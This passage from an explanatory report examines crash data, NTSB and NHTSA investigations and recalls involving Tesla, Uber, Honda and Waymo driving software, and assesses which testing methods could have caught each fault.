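Retraining raises a similar problem. Waymo pools the crashes from all of its software versions, so the resulting rate cannot be matched to the offline score of any one version and can hide a recent decline in safety. The company reasonably argues that pooling is normal in vehicle-safety research and that splitting the miles would make the results less certain.

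In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in the four areas other than Atlanta. If an update to all of those cars doubled the rate of injury crashes, the expected number in four weeks would rise from about 9 to 19, which would probably be noticeable. Serious crashes are so rare that a doubling would raise the expected number from about two a year to four, and that increase could easily be mistaken for chance. Crash data arrive too late to be used in deciding whether to release a new version, so Waymo evaluates each one beforehand, partly in simulation.

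## Crash investigations and recalls

A fleet's crash rate doesn't show why its cars crash. Two US agencies look for causes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examines selected crashes and incidents, determines a probable cause and recommends changes. NHTSA looks for defects across a model or fleet. It starts with a preliminary evaluation, can upgrade this to an engineering analysis, and can seek a recall, which for driving software usually means an update.

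Apart from recent versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the systems in the cases below were not purely end-to-end networks. That makes it easier to tell a perception fault from a planning fault, but the findings apply only indirectly to a network that turns images straight into a path.

### The crossing truck at Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a refrigerated semitrailer as the truck pulling it turned left across the car's path on a highway near Williston, Florida. The Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown, died. He was using Autopilot, which controlled the car's speed and steering. The NTSB reported on the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

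Autopilot did not warn Brown or brake. According to CarAdvice's *Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash due to ‘over-reliance on automation, lack of safeguards’*, the NTSB found that the system had worked as programmed, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise a truck crossing from an intersecting road. Tesla meant Autopilot for highways with entry and exit ramps, which have no cross traffic, but it also operated on the highway where Brown crashed.

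The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, together with Brown's overreliance on automation, and named Tesla's design as a contributing factor. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the system gave the driver "far too much leeway" to divert his attention, according to Good Morning America. The gap in perception was therefore a known limit. The criticism of Tesla concerns its driver monitoring and its decision to let people use Autopilot beyond that limit.

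The NTSB also investigated another fatal crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, where a Tesla went under a semitrailer that had failed to yield and the impact sheared off the car's roof. The board again cited the driver's inattention and faulted Tesla for not limiting the system to the conditions it was designed for.

### Changing labels in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not on a crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 running a driving system that Uber was still developing, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

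The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the car's radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact and that the system classified her as a vehicle. The system then changed its classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's lane. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, it identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her.

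A rough calculation shows how much the lost time mattered. At 40 mph, a car covers 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop it in 23 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car is only 21 metres away, too close to stop.

The sensors had therefore detected something early enough, but the software failed to classify it correctly and predict its movement. These faults are related because driving software usually predicts that a vehicle will follow its lane and that a pedestrian will move more freely. If software also discards an object's earlier positions whenever the label changes, it can't calculate that the object has been moving steadily sideways. According to the NTSB's report, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so the failure was in the planning by Uber's engineers as well as in their software.

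The safety driver was watching a video and did not see Herzberg in time. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car, according to Fortune (2019). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but one car hit a post in a bicycle lane, and in another case a safety driver had to take over to avoid a head-on crash.

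Uber expressed regret and made extensive changes. It told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is plausible, but Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they wrote the software, so the result is weak evidence that the car would have handled a different unusual crossing.

### Braking for no visible reason

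Researchers testing highway detectors had worried about the opposite error, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into 354 complaints of unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). The cars were using cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance features.

Drivers typically reported that, at highway speed, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. The road ahead was clear, and many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on it. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA says in its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), that some of the data are consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The agency does not identify what the software mistook for an obstacle.

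The reported decelerations range from 1.5 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking, to 8.9, which is close to an emergency stop. If a car loses 15 mph in two seconds and the driver behind has not yet reacted, a 20-metre gap between the cars shrinks by 6.7 metres, or a third.

Reports eventually covered about 25,900 vehicles, or 3.7% of the 695,000 under investigation, but NHTSA identified no collisions. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 to address the problem, and only three incidents were reported in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action because the demonstrated hazard was low. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

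A separate Tesla recall shows that false braking can occur even when the network has no new fault. In October 2021, an update broke the communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode. The video networks then ran less consistently and miscalculated the speeds of other vehicles, which could trigger emergency braking. Tesla says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) that it reproduced the fault on the day the first complaints arrived and began sending out a fix the next morning. The recall covered 11,728 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes.

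Honda's case involved more reported harm. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about unneeded emergency braking in Honda's CR-V and Accord, including 31 that alleged a crash. Honda argued that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. Many owners said that dealers had called the braking normal or couldn't reproduce it. In July 2026, American Honda's *2018–20 Accord/2017–19 CR-V CMBS Software Update* (2026) attributed possible unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues" and offered an update for some of the model years under investigation. This makes customer misunderstanding a less convincing explanation for the complaints as a whole.

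### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes.

NHTSA (2026) describes a defect in which FSD failed to detect that its view had degraded, as any camera's does in thick fog, and failed to warn the driver appropriately. The first failure is a perception fault, and the second concerns the handover to the driver. A late warning is of little use because a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 64 metres to stop. One second before impact it is only 30 metres away, so even a driver who reacts instantly cannot stop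 in time.

Tesla says that FSD is not a self-driving system and requires the driver to stay in control, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*. An attentive driver can see fog, but glare can blind a camera without dazzling the driver, who then has no reason to take over unless the car warns them.

NHTSA also found that Tesla may be under-reporting such crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In mid-September 2026, the case was still at the engineering-analysis stage, and the agency had not decided whether to seek a recall.

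This investigation is the closest to the networks that researchers test offline. But it also covers beta versions from before Tesla switched to an end-to-end network, so some of the nine crashes may not have involved such a network.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, close to where students were getting off. By 1 December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

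Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars that month. It says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars slowed or stopped for the bus but set off again too early. Waymo had programmed them not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. An August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus. The cars had responded correctly at first, so the fault was in prediction and planning.

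Waymo had finished updating the cars by 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported a total of at least two dozen violations in Austin, including at least four since the update. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and said the company refused. Waymo responded that its performance had improved and that it was better than human drivers around school buses.

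One of the later violations had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant was wrong or said whether the car's own software had detected the signals. It expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027.

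On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether Waymo's earlier update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In January, at least 4 of about 24 Austin violations were known to have happened after the update, so either there were many more in early 2026 or NHTSA is counting a different set of incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, though that period includes the summer holidays. The query was still open on 2 December, when Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether another recall was necessary.

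In May 2026 Waymo recalled software with a similar problem. It might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow the car without stopping it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Detecting a pedestrian promptly may not prevent a crash if the car is going too fast for its surroundings. On 23 January, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

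NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit. A slightly lower speed could have mattered. If the car braked evenly from 17 to 6 mph, the same braking would have stopped a car travelling at just under 16 mph within the same distance, assuming the child appeared equally far ahead of it.

### Which tests could have found these faults

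The official findings don't match these faults to particular research tests. The table is therefore an analysis, based on what each system reportedly did.

| Fault | Score on single frames | Altered images | Closed-loop driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response to a crossing truck | Yes, if the images include trucks from the side | Only by adding a truck | Yes, with cross traffic |
| Changing labels for a pedestrian | Wrong labels, but not the failed prediction | Unlikely | Yes, with someone crossing away from a crosswalk |
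| Tesla's unneeded highway braking | Only with a very large test set | Possibly, by adding shadows | Only with realistic shadows and long drives |
| Tesla's chip fault | No | No | Only on the car's own computers, after standby |
| No warning in glare or fog | Only if the score covers warnings | Yes, if the test requires a warning | Yes, with realistic camera images |
| Setting off too early beside a school bus | No | No | Yes, if the bus stays stopped long enough |
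| Wrong answer from a remote assistant | No | No | Only if remote staff take part |

Closed-loop driving could have exposed the most faults, but only if the tests included the right scenario. Uber's engineers had not designed their system for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so they could easily have left such crossings out of their tests too. A search such as SimFusion finds dangerous versions of a pedestrian crossing, but the tester must first decide that a pedestrian will cross.

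A test can also miss a mistake by ending too early. NAVSIM simulates a single four-second plan, while Waymo's cars made their mistake after they had slowed or stopped correctly. A longer simulation would also miss it if the test ended when the car stopped. Waymo validated its correction before releasing it, but violations still followed, at least one of which also involved a remote assistant's error.

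For the FSD crashes, DeepTest's fog rule could give the wrong result. A network passes if it steers the same way in clear air and in dense fog, even though it may no longer be able to detect a pedestrian. A better rule would thicken the fog step by step and require a warning before the network fails to detect objects within the car's stopping distance. The test would also have to count false alarms, which were the weakness of DeepRoad's check for unfamiliar images.

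The altered-image tests of steering networks could not have found the unneeded braking, because those networks don't control the brakes. Similar tests of a network that also controls speed could check that a shadow across an empty lane barely changes the car's speed.

No test of driving software could have corrected Uber's supervision of its safety drivers or Tesla's decision to let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Measuring whether drivers stay attentive takes experiments with people in the car.

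### Limits of case reports

Investigators choose cases mainly because someone was harmed or complained. The 37 earlier incidents with Uber's cars became widely known only after a death. The school-bus violations were discovered partly because Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars. A similar mistake where there is no camera may leave no record. Complaints also depend on publicity. NHTSA noticed that reports of Teslas braking unnecessarily rose around the time of a recall, the opening of its investigation and related news coverage.

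Case reports also rarely include how often the system faced the same situation without failing. Nine crashes in glare, fog or dust would be a rate of 0.9 per million miles if Tesla owners had driven 10 million miles with FSD in those conditions, but 0.009 if they had driven a billion. Without the mileage, NHTSA can still identify a defect, but nobody can calculate how risky FSD is in fog.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers has the same weakness. The company cited more than 10,000 human violations a year around Austin's school buses. If about 5,000 of those fell in half a school year, Waymo's two dozen would be roughly 0.5% of the total. Its cars would then be better than human drivers only if they made up more than 0.5% of the traffic meeting stopped buses. That threshold would be higher now, because the district has since reduced human violations. Waymo says its cars meet school buses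 thousands of times a week across the country, but that figure doesn't show how many of those buses had their stop arms out.

The software has often changed before an investigation ends. NHTSA took more than four years to close the Tesla braking case, but Tesla released its two updates within about six weeks of the start. Waymo corrected its school-bus software several weeks before it filed the recall. A final report may therefore describe a version that no longer runs on any car. Later versions can still make the same kind of mistake, as the cases of crossing trucks in Florida and school buses in Austin show.

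Much of the technical evidence also comes from the companies. Waymo and Tesla wrote the explanations in their recall reports, and Uber supplied the estimate of how its new software would have performed. These accounts can be accurate, but an outsider would need the sensor recordings and the old software to check them.
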